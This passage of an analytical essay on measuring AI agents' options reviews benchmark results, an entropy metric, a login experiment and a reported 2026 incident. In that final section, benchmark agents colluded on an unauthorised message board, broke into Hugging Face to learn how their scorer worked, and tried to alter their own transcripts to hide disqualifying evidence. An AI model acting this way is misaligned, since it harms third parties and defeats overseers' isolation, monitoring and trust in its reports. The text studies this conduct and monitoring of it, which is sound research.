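Another failure appeared in τ-bench, where agents use software tools to serve customers of an airline or a shop. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline tasks, the score rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and so did the reward. In the shop tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models scored higher. They made up many different tool calls, and each produced a different error message. The error messages in effect recorded the agent's actions,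 like the action log in the debate about Turner and colleagues' theorems.

Simpler measures of variety did even worse. Across the six combinations of model and task type in τ-bench, the variety of states an agent visited correlated with reward at −0.71, because the better models made fewer different tool calls. Effective empowerment correlated with reward at 0.71, but six data points that include a reversal are weak evidence. When an agent can fail in many ways and succeed in few, we should expect better agents to take fewer different paths.

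### Counting different ways to be right

Zhang (2026), in *Mirror Horizon*, proposes a measure that counts only successful paths. Its name, viable path entropy, suggests exactly the quantity we would want for long tasks. The definition is

log P(success) + entropy of the methods used in successful attempts.

A checking program determines which attempts succeed, and a second rule groups the successes by method so that two wordings of one solution count once. This fits the earlier conclusions that a count needs a constraint and that trajectories with equal value should count as one.

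However, the formula measures something else. It gives 0 to a model that is always right by a single method and 0.69 to a model that is right half the time by four equally common methods, so it ranks the less reliable model higher. It also doesn't recover an entropy rate when all sequences are equally likely to be sampled. Suppose an agent samples sequences of 0s and 1s this way, success means never using 1 twice in a row, and every sequence counts as its own method. Over 50 steps, the formula gives 19.9 bits, but the logarithm of the number of viable sequences is 34.9.

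The evidence so far comes from 30 school-level maths problems, three small models and 32 attempts at each problem. When Zhang raised the answer limit from 96 to 160 tokens, the score rose for both models tested at both limits. Some of that increase may come from fewer answers being cut off. At the higher limit, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than one with 3 billion. The handmade rule for grouping answers by method used features such as answer length and the number of equations, so a long and a short version of the same solution could count as two methods.

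The number of successes also limits how many methods can appear. The smallest model solved a problem about 3 times in 32 on average, so it could show only a few methods even if it knew more. Zhang describes the experiments as a pilot and lists most of these limits, but not this one. None of the tests involved actions that change an environment, so they provide no evidence about long agent tasks, though the definition may be a useful starting point for studying them.

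### Gaining access by logging in

Song and colleagues ran a controlled test of what happens when an agent can greatly enlarge its set of options. WebArena normally logs the agent in to the shop's administration pages. In the modified version, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in itself before it could do its task.

GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. A successful login took about 12 steps on average. Song and colleagues then compared the scores of the agent's typing actions, averaged within each run. Valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. The true value cannot be negative, so the estimator has errors of at least 0.094 bits. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, of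 which only 22 were invalid.

The study shows that the score can identify a moment when an agent's influence increases, without anyone specifying in advance that logins matter. That could help people monitor agents. But a monitor based on the score would also respond to an authorised login, because the score measures how much the agent gains, not whether it has permission.

Song and colleagues relate the experiment to power-seeking, but here logging in was a means to one task. Although the benchmark gave no separate reward for the login, no run could succeed without it. To find a general pull towards options, one would have to test whether the agent also logs in when its task doesn't require it. The choice was also reversible. An agent that failed to enter the password could try again, so its loss of possible futures was bounded by the length of that detour and involved no permanent change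 of rate. With ten links to choose from on each page, though, the bound for a 12-step detour is 10¹², which is too large to be a meaningful limit in a short task.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case of agents taking access they should not have had occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

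The agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Such an agent has no successful continuation within the rules, however many actions it can take. If it cares only about passing, any access that offers some chance of a pass is very valuable to it. This is the agent in the earlier example of goals of different specificity whose goal is out of reach in the restricted account.

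Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other runs there. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents already believed their tasks were impossible. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

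This suggests that the agents wanted the access as a means to a particular end. Their interest in Hugging Face also fell sharply after the access produced nothing useful about the scorer, which we wouldn't expect if they valued the access for its own sake. But many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time, which could also explain the drop.

The case resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale. Hundreds of agents with different tasks pursued the same means, and some of what they built, such as shared tools, was useful for many purposes. But all the tasks had the same scorer, so the agents' goals were much more alike than the wide range of goals the theorems cover. The 700 participants also aren't independent evidence, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in after reading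 messages from agents already taking part.

The investigation also documents actions that agents believed to be permanent. Some agents had obtained an answer by a route they thought the scorer would reject. They called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in their transcripts and disqualify them whatever they did next. They were wrong about how the scorer worked, but the belief still affected their behaviour. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, which would have let them undo the step. By 13 July they hadn't found a way to remove what the transcripts already contained.

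Other agents knowingly gave up their remaining chances. Several volunteered for experiments that could irreparably ruin their own task, to give the other agents information. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little of their budget left, and reminded poisoned agents that they had no score to lose. An agent that wanted to keep its options open would have refused. These agents behaved more like members of a group with one shared aim, willing to sacrifice an individual run once it had few useful futures left.
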